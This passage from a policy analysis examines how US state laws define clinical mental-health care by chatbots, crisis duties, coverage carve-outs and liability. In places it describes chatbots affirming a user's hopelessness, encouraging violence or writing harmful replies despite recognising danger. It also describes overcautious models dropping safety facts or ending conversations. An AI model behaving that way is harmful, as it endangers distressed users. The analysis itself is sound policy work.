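One objection to a strict severity test is practical, since a chatbot can't examine anyone. Another is one of principle, since people with serious illnesses also have ordinary conversations. A man with schizophrenia who asks for help with a cover letter is not receiving psychiatric care, but the test would classify him as a patient in every chat. A cautious operator might then refuse him help that it gives everyone else.

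The test also leaves out therapy for people whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis. *Psychotherapy for Subclinical Depression* (Cuijpers, Koole and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials of psychotherapy for people who had symptoms of depression but not the full disorder. Therapy reduced their symptoms modestly and cut their risk of major depression over the next six months by about two-fifths. The therapists in those trials were plainly doing clinical work, although no participant had the disorder.

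### Individual judgment

The judgment test concerns conclusions about a particular person, for which a licence makes someone accountable. The final text of SB 903, which GovBuddy reproduces, applied this test to questionnaires by letting AI add up a patient's score but not use the score to assess the patient.

The question "Do I have depression?" shows why that distinction makes sense. Many family doctors use the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored out of 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) found that a score of 10 or more identified 88% of people with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without it. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot this question and 80 of them have major depression. About 70 of the 80 would score 10 or more, and so would about 110 of the other 920. If the chatbot told all 180 that they had major depression, it would be right about 39% of the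 time. If 300 of the 1,000 had major depression, it would be right about 76% of the time. To interpret a score, the chatbot would need to know how common major depression is among the people who ask and what else could explain the symptoms, such as a thyroid problem or a new baby.

A chatbot can get around the judgment test by hedging. "I can't diagnose you, but what you describe is what depression looks like" is not a formal diagnosis, but most readers would take it as one. A chatbot can also make a judgment without stating it. When the chatbot suggested slow breathing to the student, it in effect concluded that the problem was nerves.

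Some of the worst replies involve no clinical judgment. For example, a chatbot makes no diagnosis or recommendation when it agrees every night that the user's family would be better off without them.

### Eight cases

The table applies all five tests to the same general-purpose chatbot, whose maker says nothing about mental health. "Yes" means the conversation would count as clinical care under that test.

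| Case | Claim | Topic | Technique | Severity | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercises for exam nerves | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same exercises for panic disorder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it recommends them as this user's treatment |
| A thought record about an argument at work | No | No | Yes | Unknown | No, if the user draws the conclusions |
| Grief after a death | No | Unclear | No | Unknown | No |
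| Diet advice to someone who may have an eating disorder | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| A question about stopping an antidepressant | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes for a personal schedule, no for general facts |
| "Do I have depression?" | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, if it answers |
| A long chat that drifts from sleep to hopelessness | No | Only later | Possibly | Unknown at first | Yes, once it judges what care the user needs |

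No case gets the same firm answer from all five tests. The claim column has the same answer in every row because the company's claims are about the product, which is the same in every case. If the company started selling this chatbot as a treatment for anxiety, the answers for exam nerves and panic disorder could both become "Yes", even though the chatbot would be giving the same instructions as before.

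The severity column is mostly "Unknown". Taking an antidepressant proves little about how ill a user is, since people also take these drugs for pain or stay on them long after they have recovered. The test in that row is the chatbot's reply. Any pharmacy leaflet warns that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and disturbed sleep, and advises patients to talk to the prescriber first. But a schedule for cutting this user's dose depends on the drug, how long they have taken it and what happened the last time they tried to stop, so a chatbot that writes one is doing the prescriber's job.

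The diet advice row is the most worrying, because that conversation may be the most dangerous of the eight after the one about hopelessness, yet four of the five tests classify it as wellness support. Even a personal calorie target wouldn't count as clinical care under the judgment test as worded, because it is a conclusion about weight, not a disorder. The severity test might classify the conversation correctly, but only for someone who already knows about the disorder. An operator can reduce the danger by having the chatbot look for warning signs, such as a low stated weight or talk of guilt after meals, but the chatbot is then screening for a disorder.

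The judgment column is the only one of the five where the answers depend mainly on what the chatbot writes. It is the most useful column for an operator because, although an operator can't control which illnesses its users have, it can train its model not to announce a diagnosis.

### Why the line resists definition

Wellness support is hard to tell from clinical care partly because of how psychiatry defines disorders. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with daily life. There are 227 combinations that meet the symptom requirement, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. A student with four symptoms doesn't qualify, nor does one who has had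 all nine for only ten days.

Kendler and Gardner's *Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) tested whether those cut-offs mark a natural boundary. They interviewed female twins from a population register and looked at whether a woman's symptoms predicted her own later depression and her twin's. The risk rose fairly steadily with the number of symptoms, rather than jumping at five as it should have if five were a real boundary. Women below the threshold were also at increased risk. The results for duration and impairment were similar. Kendler and Gardner concluded that the diagnosis may be a convention imposed on a continuum.

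The pattern extends beyond depression. *Dimensions over Categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 statistical findings on whether psychological differences between people are differences of kind or of degree. Findings of degree outnumbered findings of kind five to one, and mental disorders were no exception. Suicide risk was one of the few plausible candidates for a distinct kind. This result is tentative, but it suggests that a legal rule about suicidal danger might have a firmer basis than one about depression.

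Diagnostic criteria also differ between authorities and change over time. A widow who still longs for her husband every day and can't function eight months after his death might have prolonged grief disorder under the World Health Organization's classification, which requires at least six months. She wouldn't qualify under the current DSM, which requires twelve months for adults. Until 2013, the DSM also told clinicians not to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a death unless the symptoms were particularly severe. If the legal test for clinical care were "treating a disorder", a revision to the DSM could change whether a chatbot comforting a widow met it.

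Clinicians also apply the definitions inconsistently. In trials of the manual's fifth edition, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two professionals who meet the patient often disagree, it is unreasonable to expect an operator to know from text which users have the disorder.

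Legislatures can still draw a legal line between wellness support and clinical care, even though distress varies by degree. They already set age limits and blood alcohol limits, although maturity and driving risk change gradually. Those rules work because anyone can check a birth certificate or a breath test. A legislature could define clinical care as starting at a PHQ-9 score of 10, and the rule would be clear. But it would be hard to apply, because most users never fill in the form, and without a score nobody can tell which side of the line they are on.

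The words in a conversation don't establish whether it is clinical care either. "What would you say to a friend who felt like this?" is a standard question in cognitive behavioural therapy, but an aunt might ask it too. A therapist chooses it because of what the client said last week, has a view about which belief is keeping the client from improving, and will find out next session whether the question helped. The therapist has a plan and a responsibility that the aunt lacks, but neither appears in the transcript. A chatbot with memory falls somewhere between the two. If it remembers the belief, returns to it every evening and sets exercises, the pattern over several weeks looks more like therapy than any single message does.

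The operator also has to decide how the chatbot will behave before it knows anything about the user. "How can I sleep better?" might come from someone with noisy neighbours, a new parent, a person in the early days of a manic episode, or the student who, two hours later, will write about not waking up. Suppose the student's conversation has sixty messages, and a psychiatrist reading it afterwards would judge that depression became likely around the fortieth. Under a strict severity test, the operator was providing clinical care from the start and couldn't have known it. A fairer rule would depend on what the operator could reasonably have recognised at each point, but it would give operators a reason not to check for signs of illness unless the law also required them to.

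### Judging danger without assessing the person

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to look for suicidal ideation and refer users who express it to a crisis service, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) explains. Padilla wrote both that law and SB 903, whose triage rule would have stopped AI from judging urgency without a licensed professional's approval.

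The two sets of supporters also seemed to disagree about the technology. SB 903's sponsors wrote that AI tools "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises", but SB 243 requires operators to attempt both. The sponsors were too pessimistic about identifying crises, at least when users speak openly. In the Singapore comparison, GPT-5.5 fully recognised the risk in every conversation about an explicit plan. Their doubts about responding were better supported, since some chatbots that recognised the danger still wrote harmful replies.

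SB 243 and SB 903 conflict less than they appear to. SB 243's duty begins when a user expresses suicidal ideation, so the system has to recognise the statement but doesn't have to rank its urgency. In the final text of SB 903, the restrictions applied only when AI was "used in connection with the provision of psychotherapy services or conducting triage or screening". The reference to triage or screening could apply to anyone, including a general-purpose chatbot, but the bill defined triage by the need for psychotherapy, which a crisis line doesn't provide. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), written about the April version, also summarised the bill as regulating how licensed professionals use AI.

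The final text also contained an exception that would have let AI respond to a person's "articulated expression of serious mental health concerns" by suggesting, without prior approval, that they discuss their need for therapy with a licensed professional. This covers a user who writes plainly that they are thinking about suicide and can't cope, but it may not cover the student, who only wrote about not wanting to wake up. The exception was therefore weakest for guarded users, whose distress is hardest to detect and for whom the system most needed to use its judgment.

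| Situation | Would SB 903 have restricted it? | Conflict with a crisis duty |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot shows the 988 number after a suicidal remark | Probably not | None |
| The same chatbot asks several questions, then recommends a therapist | Arguably, unless the exception applied | Small |
| An app that matches people with therapists sorts new users by urgency | Yes | Real if nobody licensed is on duty |
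| A clinic's chatbot decides whether a patient's suicidal remark can wait until morning | Yes | Real if nobody licensed is on duty |

The clinic's chatbot is the clearest case of a real conflict. Suppose the FDA has cleared it to talk to patients with depression, and at one in the morning a patient writes that she has a plan to kill herself. SB 903's exception for cleared tools covered therapeutic conversation but not triage or the detection of emotions and mental states. The chatbot could have kept discussing her depression, but it would have needed a professional's approval to judge how urgently she needed care. If it also met the definition of a companion chatbot, SB 243 would have required it to refer her to a crisis service, which it could have done by sending the same notice to every patient who mentioned suicide. But to wake the on-call psychiatrist for some patients and not others,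 it would have had to make the judgment that SB 903 reserved for licensed professionals.

The conflict therefore arises for good crisis protocols but not for basic ones. A law that discourages questions about plans and timing would push operators to offer only a phone number.

A clinic might have solved the problem by having a psychiatrist approve the chatbot's crisis protocol in advance. The bill required "review and approval" but did not specify whether this applied to each decision or to the procedure as a whole. Governor Newsom read it as requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. Approval in advance would be quicker at night, but no licensed person would have considered the individual patient.

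Human review is also less useful if the reviewer can't safely disagree with the software. On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software. Even with AB 1979's protection for clinicians' judgment, a tired psychiatrist may find it easier to accept a "low urgency" label than to explain why it is wrong.

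AB 1988, the pause bill, handled the same tension by withholding the operator's assessment from the user during a pause. That protects the user from an alarming and possibly mistaken label, but it also hides the assessment from the person best placed to correct it. AB 1988 did not require the human moderator to be licensed, so the moderator's review would not have met SB 903's requirement in a clinic.

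A better-drafted law would distinguish between recognising that someone has mentioned suicide, estimating how soon they might be in danger, and deciding what treatment they need. A flatmate can do the first two without a licence. The law could let AI do them too, in order to connect a person with urgent help, and reserve treatment decisions for professionals. SB 903 was vetoed, so it creates no such conflict in California, but Illinois already bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. A clinic there would face the same conflict if another rule required its chatbot to respond to suicidal clients.

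### Graded duties

A law could increase the operator's duties as the signs of danger increase, instead of sorting conversations into two classes. Health services already organise care this way. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, recommends in its 2022 depression guideline that people with less severe symptoms usually start with guided self-help. That group includes people whose symptoms fall short of a diagnosis, so services can offer them help without first deciding whether they are ill.

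For a general-purpose chatbot, the duties might look like this:

| What the conversation shows | What the operator would owe the user |
|---|---|
| Everyday stress, sleep or habits | Honesty that the chatbot is AI and has no licence |
| A disorder, medication or distress that has lasted for weeks | General information, no individual diagnosis or dosing, and a suggestion to see a clinician |
| Possible suicidal thoughts | A direct question, a route to human help, and no dangerous information |
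| A plan or intent to act | All of this, plus the quickest available route to a person |

The student's conversation would start in the first row and reach the third at one in the morning. That shift would not make the earlier breathing exercise unlawful, but the chatbot would have to do more for the student from then on.

Grading replaces one disputed boundary with three, but each mistake does less harm than it would under a broad ban like the one in Illinois, and might lead only to an unnecessary suggestion to see a doctor. NICE's guideline also has a cut-off, a PHQ-9 score of 16, between less and more severe depression. This cut-off is no less arbitrary than the DSM's five-symptom threshold, but it does less harm because people on either side of it still get care.

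Mild distress calls for particular restraint, because the experts who reviewed risk levels for the Singapore tests disagreed most about early signs. At that level, it is reasonable to require a chatbot to suggest talking to someone, but not to alert a relative.

The main weakness of grading by conversation is that software must monitor everyone's messages for distress, including those of people who would object. A regulator could instead grade products by features such as long-term memory, invented characters or use by children. Inspectors could check these in advance without reading any chats, but a product grade doesn't change when a conversation about sleep turns into one about hopelessness. Some combination seems unavoidable, with product features determining which safeguards an operator must build and the conversation determining when they activate.

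A person with an eating disorder who asks only about lunch and shows no signs of the disorder would still get ordinary advice under this scheme, as they would under any rule based on visible signs.

### A list of prohibited acts

A legislature could also leave therapy undefined and ban specific acts. The law could bar a chatbot from telling users that they have a particular disorder, telling them to stop or change a prescribed drug, claiming to hold a licence, or discouraging them from seeing a clinician. An inspector could check a transcript for most of these in minutes. The ban would cover a personal schedule for coming off an antidepressant but allow breathing exercises, thought records and ordinary comfort.

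A list of prohibited acts is clear only if people can recognise the acts it names. SB 903 barred AI in therapy services from making "therapeutic decisions" without approval, a phrase nobody can apply without first deciding what therapy is. Its ban on detecting emotions was clear enough but far too broad, since a chatbot that notices a message is sad and replies gently has arguably detected an emotion. The final text needed exceptions for recommending a professional, scoring questionnaires and sending appointment reminders, so the original list was probably too general.

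Operators could also follow a list of banned acts too literally. "Many people with these symptoms turn out to have depression" is not technically a diagnosis, so a regulator would have to consider what an ordinary user would take it to mean. A company could also err the other way and train its model to drop the subject whenever a conversation gets close to a banned act. A user who asks about stopping an antidepressant should be told that sudden withdrawal can be unpleasant and that the prescriber can plan how to stop, but an overly cautious model might leave out both facts.

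Prohibitions also don't specify what a chatbot should do. A chatbot that responded with more revision tips to the student's remark about not waking up would have committed none of the prohibited acts. A short list of prohibitions works well only alongside graded duties.

### Safe harbours for tested systems

A safe harbour is a legal protection for anyone who meets a stated standard. Utah's law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers a defence if they file a policy that meets the state's requirements, but a supplier could file an excellent policy for a chatbot that behaves badly. A stronger version would protect suppliers only if independent testers found that their chatbots responded well.

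California joined Connecticut and Virginia in 2026 in creating a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, through AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale. SB 1119 separately requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. It also lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm, so the audits do not replace lawsuits. Auditors could test crisis responses under either kind of law, but whether a good result should protect the operator is a separate decision.

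Showing that serious failures are rare takes a lot of testing. If a chatbot completes *n* independent test conversations without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 3,000 such conversations to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. That is feasible with simulated users, since Transluce has already run more than 50,000 simulated conversations, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 120 serious failures a week if each of the roughly 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent had one conversation.

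Testers would also have to agree on what counts as an acceptable reply, and the DistressBench clinicians mostly could not. A certificate based on fine distinctions of tone would depend heavily on who graded the replies. Testers could limit it to matters with broader agreement, such as withholding dangerous information, not endorsing a user's hopeless beliefs, and offering a working way to reach human help in the user's country.

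Passing a test should protect an operator only for the risks the test covers. A test on suicide doesn't measure how a chatbot advises someone with an eating disorder. The protection shouldn't cover an operator that knows about a failure and doesn't fix it, and it should lapse when the company changes the model or the standing instructions. One update clearly improved GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score, and another could lower it by as much.

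Within those limits, the most valuable safe harbour would cover asking users about suicide, the first question crisis counsellors ask. An operator with a tested system would not count as practising therapy merely because its chatbot asked that question, judged how soon the user might be in danger and helped them reach a person. This would remove the legal reason some operators now have to keep their chatbots from asking.

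## Which chatbots the duties cover, and how liability shapes them

A legal duty to respond well to suicidal users helps only those who use a chatbot the law covers. The student revising at one in the morning opened a general-purpose chatbot to make a timetable. California law requires its operator to offer a crisis line only if the product counts as a companion chatbot.

### What SB 243 requires

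The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed into law that October, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Signs of this capability include human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

The key word in the definition is "capable", so coverage does not depend on what the company designed the chatbot to do, how it advertises it or what a particular user wants from it. A chatbot that most people use for spreadsheets can qualify if it could also keep a lonely person company.

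For this reason, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considers that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. Companies market such products for a wide range of tasks, but the committee observes that many of these chatbots write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and said it can "act like a friend". The committee's opinion does not bind a court, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT can't meet social needs when Altman has promoted it for that purpose.

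SB 243 exempts three kinds of product:

- bots that people use only for customer service, a company's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical help;
- video game characters that keep to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses.

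The first exemption covers bots used only for the purposes it lists, so it excludes ChatGPT, which has other uses. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that it could cover even a "study buddy" on a learning platform if the bot encouraged students and kept up a dialogue with them. The exemption for games is the best drafted of the three because it depends on what the bot can discuss, and a game character that cannot talk about self-harm has little need for a self-harm protocol.

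An operator may let a covered chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

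SB 243 does not define suicidal ideation, so a cautious operator would show the notice after the student's remark about not wanting to wake up. AB 1988, the failed pause bill, set a higher threshold for a pause, which makes sense because a pause disrupts the student much more than a notice does.

Operators must also tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. If the student were 17 and had started at eleven at night, the first reminder could come at two in the morning, an hour after the remark.

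#### Reports and lawsuits

From July 1, 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The office will publish the data, which must not identify any user.

These reports could partly replace the prevalence figures that OpenAI has not updated since 2025, but a count of notices is hard to interpret. If two operators have equally distressed users, one that shows the notice after every sad remark might report ten times as many notices as one that waits for a plain statement, without helping anyone more. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not specify a method or require them to report how many people tapped the crisis number. That figure would be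 more informative, and operators already have it or could easily collect it.

Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated SB 243 can sue. The court may order the operator to comply and award legal fees, plus the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not explain what counts as one violation. If a chatbot failed to show the notice after 40 suicidal messages from an injured user, the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $40,000. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that the right to sue has drawn attention because damages could be significant.

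The duties in SB 243 add to those in other laws, so an operator that shows every required notice can still face a negligence claim like the one in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

### New York's narrower definition

New York's companion chatbot law, which passed before California's SB 243, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, both states require operators to disclose that users are talking to a machine and to have safety protocols, but in New York only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

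A Character.AI persona that greets users by name and asks about last night's argument easily fits New York's definition. ChatGPT is harder to classify. It can remember earlier sessions and discuss personal matters for hours, but OpenAI could say it designed the product to help with tasks and that any relationship is incidental. ChatGPT might also ask about feelings only after the user raises them.

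This explains why the California Broadband & Video Association, which opposed AB 1988, asked legislators to use New York's definition instead of California's. Operators would be much more likely to fall outside it. For crisis duties, a test of what the product can do seems better, because the student needs the same response whether the operator designed a friend or a homework tool. New York's test suits rules about romantic roleplay or emotional manipulation better, because there the design itself is the problem.

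California's test may impose duties on harmless products. A language-learning bot that remembers a student's holiday might qualify. The added burden is small if the bot only has to show a crisis notice, but it grows when legislators use the same definition for audits, time limits and age checks, as California did in 2026.

### Carve-outs and the companies that wanted them

Most states have considered rules like these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026. An earlier edition, which Gluck and Fryc (2026) compiled before Newsom signed SB 1119, lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including a few from 2025. Eleven of these laws require chatbots to remind at least some users every three hours, usually that they are not talking to a human. These reminders may be popular more because they are easy to program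 and check than because of any evidence that they protect people.

The laws differ more on which products they cover and who can enforce them. In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies.

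The most important change was that every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. This exemption could free Google and Meta from the duties for many of their users, because both companies put chatbots inside products people already use for searching or messaging. The bills also limited private lawsuits, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. They narrowed the rules for children too. Hawaii's bill, for example, applied its disclosure rules for minors only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age.

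The table shows how the choice of definition could affect several products. The answers are estimates because courts may read the definitions differently and product features can change.

| Product | California's SB 243 | New York's law | A law that exempts chatbots inside other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented friend in its own app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A general-purpose chatbot in its own app | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered if it meets the law's basic definition |
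| The same chatbot inside a messaging app | Probably covered | Unclear | Exempt |
| A study bot that encourages students for months | Possibly covered | Unclear | Depends on where it runs |
| An airline's customer service bot | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |

The middle rows show why the carve-out works poorly for users in distress. A person could type the same suicidal sentence to the same model twice, and the operator would have to give them a crisis notice only in the separate app. There is a reasonable case for exempting a shop's chatbot that can discuss only deliveries. Legislators could do that by following SB 243's game exemption and basing the rule on whether the bot can discuss mental health.

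Google's role in these bills is disputed. Transformer found that Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and that its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers on particular provisions. He also defended the narrow rules on children, arguing that even Hawaii's wording might push companies to verify ages or collect too much data.

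Six months later, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) described heavy industry involvement in many state bills. It reported that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots from their rules. It also reported that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates already considered friendly to the industry.

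Lobbying of this kind is legal, and companies know things about their products that legislators need to hear. The concern is that voters may misunderstand what a law covers. NPR reported on Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana began using Character.AI's chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, in 2023. Montoya asked Colorado lawmakers for a law to make chatbots safer for children. Parents who hear that their state has passed one may reasonably assume that it covers the chatbot on their child's phone.

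Governors signed the bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska enacted a different one. Some carve-outs may have changed before the bills became law, since in March Colorado's legislators were still discussing amendments to remove them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank rather than an operator, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) for clear definitions with exemptions and for rules on conversations in which children mention suicide. It opposes checking every user's age and prefers a system that flags children's accounts. A law can define chatbots narrowly and still impose serious crisis duties, provided the definition covers the products people actually confide in.

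### What Adam's Law adds for children

Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the law probably applies to the operators of ChatGPT and Gemini. It exempts chatbots that universities or employers provide only for education or work.

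Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. The law relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot will probably check ages, because otherwise it would have to apply children's time limits to adults until it actually knew they were adults.

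#### Time limits

By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, so they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. A parent can also block access completely for a child under 16.

These limits apply to homework as well as companionship, since the definition covers the whole product. If the student were 17 and had opened the chatbot at eleven, the session would have ended at midnight, an hour before the remark about not waking up. The student might then have gone to bed, or might have come back after a short break, since the law does not specify how long a break must last.

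SB 1119's time limits are harder to apply when a child mentions suicide in the fifty-ninth minute, because the bill makes no explicit exception for a crisis. A sensible operator would at least keep the crisis number and a call button on the screen after the chat stopped. It would be better still if regulators confirmed that the chatbot could keep helping the child reach someone.

The law also requires operators to turn off push notifications and, for younger children, memory that carries over between conversations. For those aged 16 and 17, an operator can leave memory on only if it has effective safeguards to keep the chatbot's protections from gradually weakening. That rule responds to the failures in long conversations that OpenAI has acknowledged. Information needed to keep a child safe does not count as memory under the law, so an operator could probably keep using short notes about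 earlier signs of suicide risk.

#### Safety policies and crisis alerts

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If the operator allows children to use the chatbot, it must also publish a child safety policy that describes these steps.

The operator also needs a crisis protocol that refers children to a suitable service. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to connect with 988 or another helpline, or do both. It can notify the parent as long as this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

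*A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, lists notifying a parent among the requirements for a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Under the signed text, however, a helpline button is enough. An operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only after it learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on conversations with the chatbot. It must then keep the relevant records for at least three years.

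Allowing either an alert or a button is defensible because some children face danger at home. But a button relies on a frightened child to use it, and it costs the operator less than building a reliable alert system. Parents who have read the press release may expect an alert even if the operator provides only a button.

#### Prohibited replies

SB 1119 goes further than SB 243 in regulating what a chatbot writes. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or reliance on it for emotional support, and from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. The law also restricts diagnosis and treatment, except by chatbots that the FDA regulates as medical devices and that fall under HIPAA.

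Most items on this list concern acts that an auditor could find in a transcript, but the rule on reliance is vaguer. "You can always talk to me" might comfort a lonely 14-year-old but also encourage the child to stop talking to friends. To be safe, an operator could have its chatbot end every supportive reply by suggesting that the user speak to someone else, but that would soon become as easy to ignore as a repeated banner.

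#### Who can sue

Liability under SB 1119 is wider than under SB 243 in some ways and narrower in others.

| Question | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case? | A person injured by a violation | A child with actual harm, a parent on the child's behalf, or a public prosecutor |
| Is there a minimum award? | $1,000 per violation | No |
| What can prosecutors seek? | The law gives them no specific penalty | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
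| Does emotional harm count? | The law sets no special threshold | Only serious emotional distress, in a private case |

A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million. A family that sued would have to prove its losses and show that the violation caused them. Private plaintiffs can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and prohibited replies, but not over a missing risk assessment.

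According to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026), earlier drafts would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The bill that passed included neither provision.

The signed text also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for users whom an operator knows to be minors, including the three-hour reminders. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for new California laws, but the new protections begin six months later. Unless another law covers those six months, operators will owe known minors fewer chatbot-specific duties than they did in 2026. SB 243's crisis notice will apply throughout.

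### The argument that liability makes chatbots withdraw

Some critics think more lawsuits would make chatbots worse for people in distress. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh argue that holding companies liable could escalate users' distress and discourage them from disclosing it. In May 2026, Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* applied their argument to California's law.

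Liability can push a company toward the more harmful policy when it has to pay for only some of its mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that across 10,000 conversations with distressed users, continuing to talk would lead to two serious injuries and stopping would lead to four. If families can sue over what a chatbot wrote but not over its ending the conversation, the company faces two possible lawsuits for talking and none for stopping, so it saves money by choosing the policy that injures more people. It also earns nothing for the thousands of users who feel better after talking.

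The example assumes that talking is safer on average, which no study has established for people in crisis. If stopping led to two injuries and talking to four, the same liability would push the company toward the safer choice. The example also assumes that courts would never blame a company for abandoning a user. A court might well do so if a chatbot had encouraged someone to depend on it for months and then stopped replying after a suicidal message.

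Techdirt predicts that SB 243 will lead chatbots to respond to "any hint of emotional distress" by giving crisis numbers or ending the conversation. It says the law requires a protocol for chatbots that engage in mental health conversations and exposes providers to liability if a conversation is later linked to harm.

SB 243's notice duty begins when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, so a student's complaint about exams would not trigger it. The statute does not require the chatbot to end the conversation, so an operator could show a user the 988 number and let the chat continue until morning. A person who is later injured has a claim under SB 243 only if the injury resulted from a violation.

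Techdirt has a better case on two points. The phrase "suicide, or self-harm content" is vague, and a cautious lawyer might worry that it covers even the question "Are you thinking about suicide?" The reporting section also requires operators to describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user", which, read alone, could suggest that the legislature wanted chatbots to stay silent on the subject. The main duty does not support so broad a reading, but legislators could remove the doubt by stating that chatbots may ask about suicide and discuss safety.

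The law also gives operators a reason to show too many notices. Leaving out a required notice could cost an operator at least $1,000 if someone is injured, while showing an unnecessary one costs almost nothing and breaks no rule. Operators will therefore set their detectors to react to weak signals. The prediction that chatbots will show crisis numbers too often is plausible, but SB 243 gives operators little reason to end conversations.

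Operators already use referrals to defend themselves. In March 2026, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, sued Google. NPR reports that the family alleges Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models "are not perfect" and, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), noted that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline multiple times. OpenAI made a similar point about Adam Raine. If repeated referrals help a company in court, its lawyers will want its chatbot to make many of them, whether or not they help users.

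### The case for a duty of care

The opposing view is that operators should owe users reasonable care, as the makers of other products do. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait*, Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asks Congress to hold chatbots to the principles of healthcare, including accountability. An operator can see patterns across millions of conversations, test a new model before release and withdraw one that fails, whereas a family usually learns what a chatbot wrote only after something terrible has happened.

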